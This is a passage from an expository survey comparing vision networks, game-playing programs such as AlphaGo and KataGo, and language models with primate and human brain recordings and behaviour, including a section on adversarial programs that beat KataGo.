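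Networks and people also differed in how much they relied on texture. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape more than 95% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network, the figure was only about 22%. Training the same design on pictures with scrambled textures raised it to about 81%, so the reliance on texture came largely from the training images.

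Monkeys, like people, appear to rely more on shape than on texture to recognize objects. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization behavior*, trained three macaques to sort pictures into animate and inanimate things. The monkeys still did well on silhouettes and on cartoons without natural textures, but not on scrambled pictures that preserved only texture-like, mid-level features. However, their choices across the sorting tasks correlated better with networks trained on images alone, whereas people's choices correlated better with networks that had also learned from language.

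The timing of neural responses was another problem. AlexNet and most of its successors are feedforward, so signals pass through their layers once, from input to output. The ventral stream also has many backward and sideways connections. In 2019 a team at MIT tested 1,320 images and found 266 "challenge" images that primates find easy and AlexNet finds hard, and 149 on which the two did about equally well. IT neurons started firing equally early for both sets, but researchers could identify the object from their activity about 30 milliseconds later for the challenge images.

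Feedforward networks predicted about half the variance of the earliest response in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, but less than 20% of the variance between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared. During the extra time, signals are probably travelling along the return connections. Much deeper feedforward networks and shallower networks with loops both predicted the late responses better, which suggests that extra layers can partly substitute for extra time.

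### When better recognition stopped helping

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks of middling accuracy at image recognition best predicted recordings from inferotemporal (IT) cortex. The recordings came from three datasets hosted by Brain-Score, a public website that ranks models by how well they predict neural data. If selection for recognition made networks brain-like, more accurate networks should have kept becoming better models of IT.

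They then tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys and saw the same trade-off. One network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as another with 84.9%. Neither learning without labels nor training against adversarial images, which researchers had proposed as more brain-like, made a difference. The new recordings covered only 95 neurons, all in regions that respond strongly to faces, and 14 images per monkey, but their agreement with the Brain-Score data makes it less likely that the result is specific to those neurons.

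Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the best brain scores rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where networks explained roughly half of the neural variance, and then fell. Of the hundreds of networks in a second comparison, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. The human baseline was five people, too few to show that the four networks were strictly superhuman, but accuracy had not stopped at the human score. One of the four, released in 2023, matched the inferotemporal cortex only as well as a small 2019 network designed for phones.

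To find out what the networks were using, the researchers used an online game in which people highlight the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. They compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The closest network captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Among more accurate networks, agreement dropped steeply as they came to rely on background textures and even on labels and watermarks. Watermarks may be good clues to what an internet photograph shows, but they don't help a monkey recognise objects.

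Linsley and colleagues had already tried a remedy in 2023, called the neural harmonizer. It adds a second training penalty for the difference between the network's map and the human one. Six networks trained this way predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the others. Since these networks used ordinary designs, the mismatch seems to come mostly from the training data and the objective, and is not inevitable in a system made of artificial units. Researchers have since reported a similar divergence in language models.

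### A larger study with the opposite result

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Among the 594 vision networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to resemble the brain more, with a correlation of 0.53. The other 36 were language models, which received captions of the photographs. Their resemblance to the brain had a correlation of 0.89 with their general test performance.

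The resemblance measure was centered kernel alignment. In outline, the researchers work out how similarly a network responds to each pair of images, which gives a large table of similarities. They make another table from the brain scans and score how well the two agree. Unlike an encoding model, this involves no fitting of one system to the other. The studies also differ in other ways:

| | Decline past about 70% accuracy | Overall rise |
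|---|---|---|
| Networks | 135 in 2023, hundreds in 2025 | 594 vision networks |
| Recordings | Electrodes in monkey IT | Scans of the human cortex |
| Measure | Regression from the network's best layer | Agreement between similarity tables |
| Trend | Best scores at each level of accuracy | Correlation across all networks |

The last row could explain part of the conflict. If five networks with accuracies of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% had brain scores of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 45, the correlation would be 0.92, even though the most accurate network had a lower brain score than the second most accurate. But this can't explain all of the conflict, because the trend line through Shen and colleagues' data lies entirely above 70% accuracy and still rises.

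The recordings and measures probably matter more. Each point in a brain scan averages the activity of a great many neurons over several seconds, so it combines the early and late responses that the MIT team separated. A similarity table mainly reflects the broad layout of a representation, such as whether animals are grouped apart from furniture. More accurate networks could keep getting closer to the brain's layout while getting worse at predicting individual neurons. Testing the same networks with both measures on both kinds of recording would show how much each difference contributes.

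Even a close match in layout is weak evidence of a shared procedure. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell (2024) found that language models predict activity in macaque visual cortex in much the same pattern as in people. Macaques have no language, so Conwell attributes the match to the structure of the visual world, which language also reflects. The 2026 version of *Alignment between Brains and AI*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also cautions that its language results reflect the meaning of the images.

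Shen and colleagues also found that resemblance to the brain came early in training. In a family of vision networks, it reached about 85% of its maximum after 20% of the training examples, while accuracy rose more gradually. In the 2025 version of their paper, they suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary stepping stone to high performance. In the ICML version, they call them only an early correlate of learning. The timing cannot establish more than that, since a network might learn the broad layout first because it is easiest to learn.

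### Predicting the network from the brain

All the encoding models so far predicted brain activity from network activity. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, also predicted network activity from brain activity. Kohitij Kar, who had worked on the MIT experiment, now runs a laboratory at York University in Toronto.

Suppose the recorded neurons respond to an object's shape and colour, while a network's units respond to shape, colour and background texture. The network's units contain everything needed to predict the neurons' responses, so the forward score is perfect. But the neurons' responses cannot be used to predict the texture unit. Extra features never lower a network's forward score, no matter how many there are.

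The procedure has these steps:

1. Show macaques 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars and faces, and record the responses in IT. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, an earlier account of the work, give 288 recording sites in two animals.
2. Run the same images through a network and record the activity of its units.
3. Fit the usual encoding model, which predicts each neuron from the units. Its brain score is the forward score.
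4. Swap the roles, so that the regression predicts each unit from the neurons.
5. Do both again with a second monkey in place of the network. PyPI's *Reverse Predictivity*, the documentation for the researchers' software, treats the match between animals as a biological upper bound.

The better networks explained about 50% of the variance in the monkeys' neural responses, but the neurons failed to predict many of the units in those same networks. When one monkey's neurons were used to predict another's, the predictions worked about equally well in both directions. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers also used 300 further pictures showing the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

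Between two monkeys, a similar sample of neurons predicts as well in one direction as in the other, so neither noise in the neurons nor a sample of only a few hundred is enough by itself to explain the asymmetry. The networks contain features that a linear combination of the recorded neurons does not reproduce.

Muzellec and Kar divide the units into "common" ones, which activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex predicts well, and "unique" ones, which it does not. In the earlier account, the most predictable tenth of units matched the performance of people and monkeys across images better than the least predictable tenth did. This held across kinds of object. The monkey neurons that another monkey's neurons predicted best also predicted human behaviour better, so some of the effect may be a property of predictable signals in general.

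Dodaro (2026), in *CIAN Seminars*, reports from a talk by Muzellec that larger networks and training for a single task raised the forward score but lowered the reverse one. Training on several tasks that matter to behaviour helped to avoid this imbalance. These results fit Linsley and colleagues' explanation, since a network with spare capacity and only one task can learn whatever raises its score on that task.

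The brain may still have the features in the unique units. The electrodes reached a tiny fraction of IT, and the second monkey's electrodes sampled the same area, so the control can't rule out that neurons elsewhere carry them. The brain could also hold the same information in a form that a linear regression misses. The asymmetry also doesn't show how much a network relies on its unique units, which an experimenter could test by switching them off and measuring the drop in accuracy.

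Researchers disagree about how much freedom the mapping should allow. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also argues for testing both directions, as one would when comparing two animals. But it rejects matching units to neurons one by one, because even human brains differ too much for that. The number of neurons in the cortex can vary twofold between people. It proposes allowing the kinds of transformation that map one animal's responses onto another's. A network that fails under a plain linear mapping might pass under this rule.

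### Controlling neurons and seeing motion

If a model captures what drives a neuron, researchers should be able to use it to control that neuron. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks* describes how Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images for sites in V4. The resulting texture-like patterns drove firing 39% above the highest rate that natural images had produced. The network had therefore captured enough about those neurons to guide the design of effective images unlike any photograph.

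In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), leading models predicted brain activity about equally well but differed in how well they could generate images that set a neuron's firing precisely.

Most of the experiments above used still pictures, but networks also differ from the visual cortex in how they respond to motion. After someone watches stripes drift to the right for half a minute, a stationary object appears slightly left of its true position. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026) measured an average shift of 0.2 degrees in people. The position encoded in macaque IT shifted the same way, although the image on the retina had not changed. Feedforward, looped and video networks encoded the object's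 position but showed no such shift. The shift appeared when the researchers applied a transformation derived from the IT recordings to a network's representations.

An illusion is an error, so a network that lacks it locates the object more accurately but is less like a primate. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026), another study from the same laboratory, found that people and macaque IT coped well when a moving object's appearance changed but its motion stayed the same, whereas most networks trained to recognise things in video did not. The networks that best matched IT were "world models", which learn by predicting what will happen next, and these also coped well with the change in appearance. None of the networks reproduced the timing of IT's response, which reflects an object's appearance first and its motion a moment later.

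## Game programs that passed the best players, 1997 to 2025

Chess and Go, unlike image recognition, have world champions. Games therefore showed early and fairly clearly whether a machine could outdo the best person at something people find intellectually hard.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. IBM's *Deep Blue* reports that Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before, and that the machine could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A person examining one position a second would need more than six years to examine that many.

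A program of this type tries each legal move, each reply to it, each answer to that reply, and so on to some depth. It then scores the resulting positions with a formula that adds up features such as the remaining pieces and the king's safety, and plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. It saves time by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice. For example, if one reply wins the queen for nothing, the program can reject the move without examining the other replies.

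Much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people, since IBM hired grandmasters to advise its engineers. But no person could carry out its search, so in Marr's terms the machine did the same task as Kasparov with a very different algorithm. Deep Blue won the six-game match by one point, which by itself doesn't establish that it was the better player. But chess programs kept improving, and within a decade or so the best players had no realistic chance against them.

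### AlphaGo and move 37

The same approach did not work in Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a typical chess game has about 80 moves with 35 options each, and a typical Go game has about 150 moves with 250 options each. That makes roughly 10¹²³ possible lines of play in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go. Researchers also had no good formula for scoring a Go position.

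Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo around two kinds of neural network. A policy network suggests moves, and a value network estimates who will win. The policy network first learned to imitate human players from 30 million positions in online games, until it could predict their moves 57% of the time. A copy then played earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning, and came to beat the original network in more than 80% of games. The value network learned from the results of these self-play games.

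In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, because its networks picked out the promising ones. Silver and colleagues called this approach "perhaps closer to how humans play". AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained to imitate people than with the stronger one trained through self-play. The researchers suggested that people's moves cover a varied range of good options, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best move.

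AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the professionals watching. Scientific American quotes one of them, An Young-gil, calling it "rare and intriguing". DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. Imitation of human play influenced which moves the program considered first, but the final choice depended on its search, which rated the positions after this move as good for AlphaGo.

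### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes in a position and gives both a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights start out random, so at first it plays at random. Training then repeats this loop:

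1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position.
2. Within a simulation, the program always follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far. U is a bonus for exploring:

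   U = c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, T is the total number of simulations that have tried any move in that position, and c is a constant. The bonus is larger for moves that the network rates as likely, and it shrinks as the search tries them.
3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the most simulations tried. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
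4. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the share of simulations that each move received, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best network so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. Whichever network is kept then plays the next 25,000 games against itself.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the move does well in the search and 800 of the 1,600 simulations try it. Training then pushes the network's probability from 10% towards 50%. The next search starts from this better guess and finds better moves, which become the new target. The loop uses no data from human play, so such data does not limit how well the program can play.

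The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale:

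| Program | Trained on human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, before self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master corresponds to an expected score of about 87%, close to the actual 89%. AlphaGo Master was far above the human level even though its training had started with human games, so a program that first learns from people can surpass them if it then trains through self-play. The last row shows that without search, AlphaGo Zero's rating dropped by more than 2,000 points, to slightly below AlphaGo Fan's.

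### Predicting human moves and winning games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as the three-day one on human games alone, and compared the two. They tested both on games between professionals, which neither had trained on:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
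| Self-taught, larger, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. The self-taught program was also better at predicting the winners of professional games. Silver and colleagues suggested that it might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

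The comparison has some limits. The human games in the training data were mostly between amateurs, so a network trained only on professional games might have played better. The self-taught networks, which had never seen a human game, also agreed with professionals on about half of all moves, even though a typical position offers a couple of hundred options. Two players can find the same good move without one copying the other. The larger network, which was stronger, agreed with professionals slightly more often than the smaller one did, so stronger play is not always less like human play.

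AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that the program had removed "a primary limit on how smart machines can become", their dependence on human knowledge. That is fair for Go. It was less clear how many other tasks a program could learn without human examples. It was also less clear whether imitation always imposes such a limit, as a chess model has since outplayed the players it learned from.

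### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

Later in 2017 DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaZero. AlphaZero passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and the leading shogi program, Elmo, after less than two. These times are short mainly because the self-play ran on 5,000 specialised chips. A single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same four hours of self-play.

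The fully trained programs then played matches of 100 games:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Many experts believe that chess ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, the 72 draws partly reflect a limit of the task, because even a perfect player can't force a win against an opponent who makes no serious mistake. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws also narrow the differences between chess ratings, so a program can improve a great deal without its rating rising much.

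AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues described AlphaZero's search as arguably more "human-like", but that is true only relative to Stockfish, because AlphaZero still considered nearly five million positions when given a minute for each move.

DeepMind used a general method but trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. A person who knows only shogi would also play Go badly, but could learn it without forgetting shogi or starting again from random moves.

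### How weak players beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that trains by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did, and it is far stronger than any person in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it. These adversaries played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own side of the games. They could use KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's weights.

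The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under a computer scoring rule. A simple fix stopped this. The second adversary, trained with 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, exploited a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the whole ring.

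More search helped only partly:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary was so weak at Go in general that it lost to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his online games against a leading KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

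KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, but with further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs by training new adversaries against the result. These win rates are for repaired programs running 65,536 simulations a move:

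| Repair | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| More practice from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an adversary, then retraining KataGo to beat it | 42% |
| A transformer, the design used in language models, in place of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

All three adversaries still used rings, with variations that Tseng and colleagues say a person could handle just as easily. Because the transformer also failed, they suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays a copy of itself rarely meets these positions and may never learn to judge them. The repairs had some effect. Another adversary, trained against the program from the nine rounds, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

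KataGo is superhuman against people who play Go in the ordinary way, but the version that Wang and colleagues attacked was not superhuman against anyone who knew the trick. The adversarial programs also showed that a program can beat KataGo without being able to beat people, so a program's strength against people cannot be safely inferred from its wins over a program that beats them. AlphaGo Zero's rating rests partly on this kind of inference, although nobody has suggested that it won by such a trick.

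The attack was harsher than anything a human champion faces, because no one can play millions of practice games against a frozen copy of a champion. But a champion who lost a ring of stones once would probably recognise the threat the next time, while KataGo needed retraining and still lost to variations of the attack. Its mistakes were quite unlike human ones, as are those that image-recognition networks make on adversarial images.

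### Chess ideas that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People may be able to learn new chess ideas from programs that outplay them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for patterns of activity in AlphaZero's network that corresponded to ideas missing from human games. They kept only the ideas that another network could learn from examples, and picked positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, and all four did better on new ones after studying AlphaZero's choices.

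This result gives limited support to Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever any other mind can. Schut and colleagues selected ideas that were likely to be teachable, so AlphaZero may have others that no person could use. Four players are also too few to measure how much such training helps.

### Rules, rewards and practice

Programs showed that the best human players of chess, shogi and Go were well below the highest level of play possible in principle. Some features of these games made this easier to discover. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could work out exactly what any sequence of moves would lead to, whereas no one can simulate a patient or an economy so precisely. The reward was also unambiguous because the rules determine who has won, while no such rule determines whether an essay is good or a policy is wise.

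The third feature was almost unlimited practice. Someone who played five games of Go a day for 50 years would play about 91,000, so AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games amount to more than 50 such lifetimes. It played better than people but needed far more experience, so its success doesn't settle Chollet's later claim that people learn from experience nearly as efficiently as possible. When each attempt at a task takes months or puts someone in danger, learning efficiently could matter more than how well a program would perform after millions of attempts.

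## Language models compared with brain recordings, 2018 to 2026

No other animal can read a story, so comparisons between language models and brains depend on human recordings. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow, which show where activity occurs to within a few millimetres but lag behind it by several seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head, which gives precise timing but only a rough location. Electrodes placed on the brain give precise timing and location, but surgeons implant them only in patients who need them, usually for epilepsy.

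Many of these studies look only at the language network, a set of regions, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond selectively to language. Researchers locate it in each person by finding the tissue that responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words.

The first encoding models for language used hand-chosen features or static word vectors. A static vector is a single list of numbers for each word, so "bat" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the baseball bat. In 2018, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth found that a neural language model that took the preceding words into account predicted fMRI responses to stories better than static vectors did.

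### Prediction and the order of processing

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with fMRI recordings of people reading short passages, fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, and electrode recordings from patients reading single sentences. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019, had the highest brain score, and on the passages it accounted for 100% of the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, so the researchers suggested that the brain's language system might also be optimised for prediction. Models with random weights also scored well, which suggested that the transformer design was somewhat brain-like even before training.

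A model that scored 100% explained only about 10% of the variation in the recordings for the passages, because the noise ceiling was a correlation of about 0.32 (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The ceiling also leaves out anything specific to one person's brain, because Schrimpf and colleagues estimated it by predicting each person's brain activity from other people's.

In a 2022 study, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues looked for signs of prediction in the brain. Nine epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes listened to a half-hour podcast. The researchers fitted separate encoding models to the brain activity at many moments before and after the start of each word. The language model's representation of a word predicted brain activity even before the patient heard the word.

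That looks like anticipation, but the statistics of language could also explain it. "Birthday" often follows "happy", so the brain's response to "happy" is statistically related to the vector for "birthday" even if the listener anticipates nothing. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, report that the effect remained with static vectors, after the removal of highly predictable word pairs, and after a correction for the vectors of the preceding words. The researchers, some of whom worked on the original study, accept that its interpretation is still in dispute. They add that an encoding model fitted to the brain activity before a word does not work on the activity after it, so the brain isn't simply activating the coming word early.

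Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, asked whether models and brains form their representations in the same order. Three people listened to 10 hours of audiobooks in an MEG scanner, and 22 models processed the same text. The researchers took nine layers from each model and followed these steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts a layer's activity from the MEG signal at one moment relative to the start of a word. This runs from brain to model, like the reverse score in the monkey experiments.
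2. Repeat this for other moments, from 2.5 seconds before the word to 3 seconds after it, and find when the match is best.
3. Correlate the time of the best match with the depth of the layer.

Early layers matched early brain responses, and deep layers matched later ones. When the researchers averaged nine of the models together, the correlation between layer depth and response time was 0.99. Untrained models showed no such order. In a family of models that differed only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44, which could be chance, with 14 million weights to 0.96 with 12 billion. It also rose with context, from 0.19 when one model had no preceding words to 0.93 when it had 1,000.

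Shared prediction doesn't seem to explain the order. If it did, the order should weaken sharply for words that nobody could have predicted, but the correlation was 0.83 for the most surprising quarter of words and 0.92 for the most expected quarter. The timing of the layers did not differ significantly between the two groups. The effect also appeared in models that keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word, so it is not specific to transformers.

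The order of intermediate steps is better evidence of a shared procedure than a match at a single stage, and could help to tell the carrying box from the counting box. But it is still coarse evidence, because any system that first identifies a word and then works out its meaning in context might show the same order, whatever method it uses for either step. A correlation of 0.99 across nine averaged points measures only how regular the order is, not how closely any layer matches the brain. Three listeners are enough to show that the effect exists, but not how much it varies between people.

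### How a model with no language in it beat GPT2-XL

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, concentrating on the passages, which came from two experiments. In the first, nine people read 384 sentences in 96 passages, and in the second, six people read 243 sentences in 72 passages. The scanner took one image after each sentence.

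Schrimpf and colleagues, like several later teams, had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test data. The first, second and fourth sentences of a passage could therefore be in the training data while the third was in the test data. This is a problem because fMRI signals change slowly, so images taken close together are alike regardless of what the person is reading. Suppose the signal in one block of tissue is 5 after the first sentence, 6 after the second and 8 after the fourth. Someone who knew nothing about the third sentence could guess 7 and would probably be close.

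Feghhi and colleagues built a model that could only make this kind of guess. It contains no information about any word. It represents each sentence by a list with one position for every sentence in the experiment. The list starts with a 1 in the sentence's own position and zeros everywhere else. The researchers then blur the 1 into the positions of nearby sentences from the same passage, so the lists overlap for neighbouring sentences but not for sentences from different passages.

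With shuffled data, this model had a higher brain score than GPT2-XL in both experiments. It also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled data, but the middle layers scored highest when the researchers held out whole passages. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second.

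Some of the overlap may be due to language. Neighbouring sentences are usually about the same subject, so a brain region that responds to the subject would also produce similar images for them. But the shuffled test can't separate this effect from slow changes in the signal, so a high score on it is poor evidence that a model processes sentences as people do.

The researchers then held out whole passages and examined the untrained models. Together, a sentence's length and its position in the passage predicted brain activity better than any combination that included an untrained GPT2-XL. After correction for the number of tests, the untrained model did not significantly improve the predictions in any block of tissue.

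An untrained network's representations happen to reflect both the length of a sentence and its position in the text. The network's units apply a fixed function that turns inputs averaging zero into outputs averaging slightly more than zero. Feghhi and colleagues added up the outputs for all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences had larger totals. GPT-2 also adds a vector to each token to mark its position in the text. These vectors are random before training, but they are the same for every text, so sentences in the same position get similar representations.

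Length, position and static word vectors also accounted for most of the trained GPT2-XL's score. Information about word senses and sentence structure added a little more. So on this dataset, only a small part of the score is evidence that GPT2-XL and people combine words into sentences in similar ways.

Word length can mislead in a similar way. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that had processed only text but could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which responds to sound. The models' representations contained the number of letters in each word, and words with more letters usually have more sounds. When Toneva's team disrupted this information, the models could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

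### Where the resemblance levels off

Schrimpf was also a senior author on the later study *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), which tested models more strictly by holding out entire topics or stories. On the passages, this halved the trained models' raw scores and reduced the untrained models' scores even more.

They also required that a model's score drop when it received random tokens instead of the text people had read. Encoding models passed this test, but centered kernel alignment, the measure Shen and colleagues had used to compare 630 networks with the brain, failed it. On these language datasets, it gave similar scores to real text and random tokens, and it rated untrained models above trained ones. This is a reason for caution about results that depend on the measure, though it doesn't show that the measure fails on photographs.

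Even under the stricter rules, untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the design of the networks, specifically how they mix information across words. Networks that combined the words of a sentence, even by averaging them, scored higher than networks that used only the last word, and information about word position helped further. Feghhi and colleagues instead attribute the untrained models' score to sentence length and position. The explanations may overlap, because a network that combines words and marks their positions may also pick up sentence length and position.

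The main experiment followed the Pythia family of models through training. Pythia's developers trained every size of model on the same text and saved copies at regular stages. AlKhamissi and colleagues took eight sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and 34 copies of each, from untrained to fully trained on about 300 billion tokens. They compared the models with five sets of brain recordings, using only the units in each model that responded more to sentences than to made-up words. Neuroscientists use the same comparison to locate the language network in a person.

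Brain scores hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens of training. They then rose sharply until around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through, and stayed level after that. The curves were very similar for models of very different sizes.

To find out what the models were learning during the rise, the researchers gave each copy two groups of tests. The first tested what they call formal competence, or knowledge of the rules of a language. A typical item checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "the keys to the cabinet were missing" than to the same sentence with "was". The second tested functional competence, which includes knowledge of the world, common sense and social reasoning. Formal competence levelled off early, as the brain scores did, and predicted those scores significantly better than functional competence, which kept improving long after the brain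 scores had stopped.

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly represents the structure of language. The timing fits this conclusion, but many things change early in training, and the brain scores began to rise before the grammar scores did. The researchers suggest that the grammar tests may detect progress late because they score each answer only as right or wrong. The levelling off also applies only to the language network. People seem to do much of their reasoning in other regions, so a model could come to resemble those regions later in training without affecting these scores.

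Up to about 2 billion tokens of training, model copies that predicted text better had higher brain scores. After that, prediction kept improving, but its link with brain scores weakened. AlKhamissi and colleagues connect the change with evidence that language models surpass people at predicting the next word, though they did not themselves measure people's predictions.

The researchers compared the models with reading times from 180 people who had read stories one word at a time. Early in training, the words to which a model assigned a low probability tended to be the ones that people read slowly. This match weakened as the models got better at prediction, plausibly because a well-trained model can predict obscure names and phrases that would slow down most readers. Late in training, the larger models' brain scores tended to be higher when their match with reading times was lower.

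The language models' brain scores levelled off, whereas Linsley and colleagues found that in vision the best scores fell once networks became accurate enough. Noise in the recordings can't explain the plateau, because the scores were still below the noise ceiling.

Studies disagree about whether larger models match the brain better. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that larger models did not reliably have higher brain scores when the same number of units was used from each. Larger models give a regression more units to choose from, which could explain some earlier reports that size helps. But Raugel and colleagues reduced every layer to 50 numbers and still found that the match with the brain improved with size before levelling off. They used a different kind of recording and ran the regression in the opposite direction, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

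### Making a model less like the brain

All of these studies measured how closely existing models resembled the brain. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to remove that resemblance. They started with three small language models and fMRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme. They trained each model to keep predicting words, and trained an extra output to predict the reader's brain activity. They reversed the error signal from this output before it reached the rest of the network, so the network's weights changed to make brain activity harder to predict. Control models went through the same procedure with the brain images in scrambled order.

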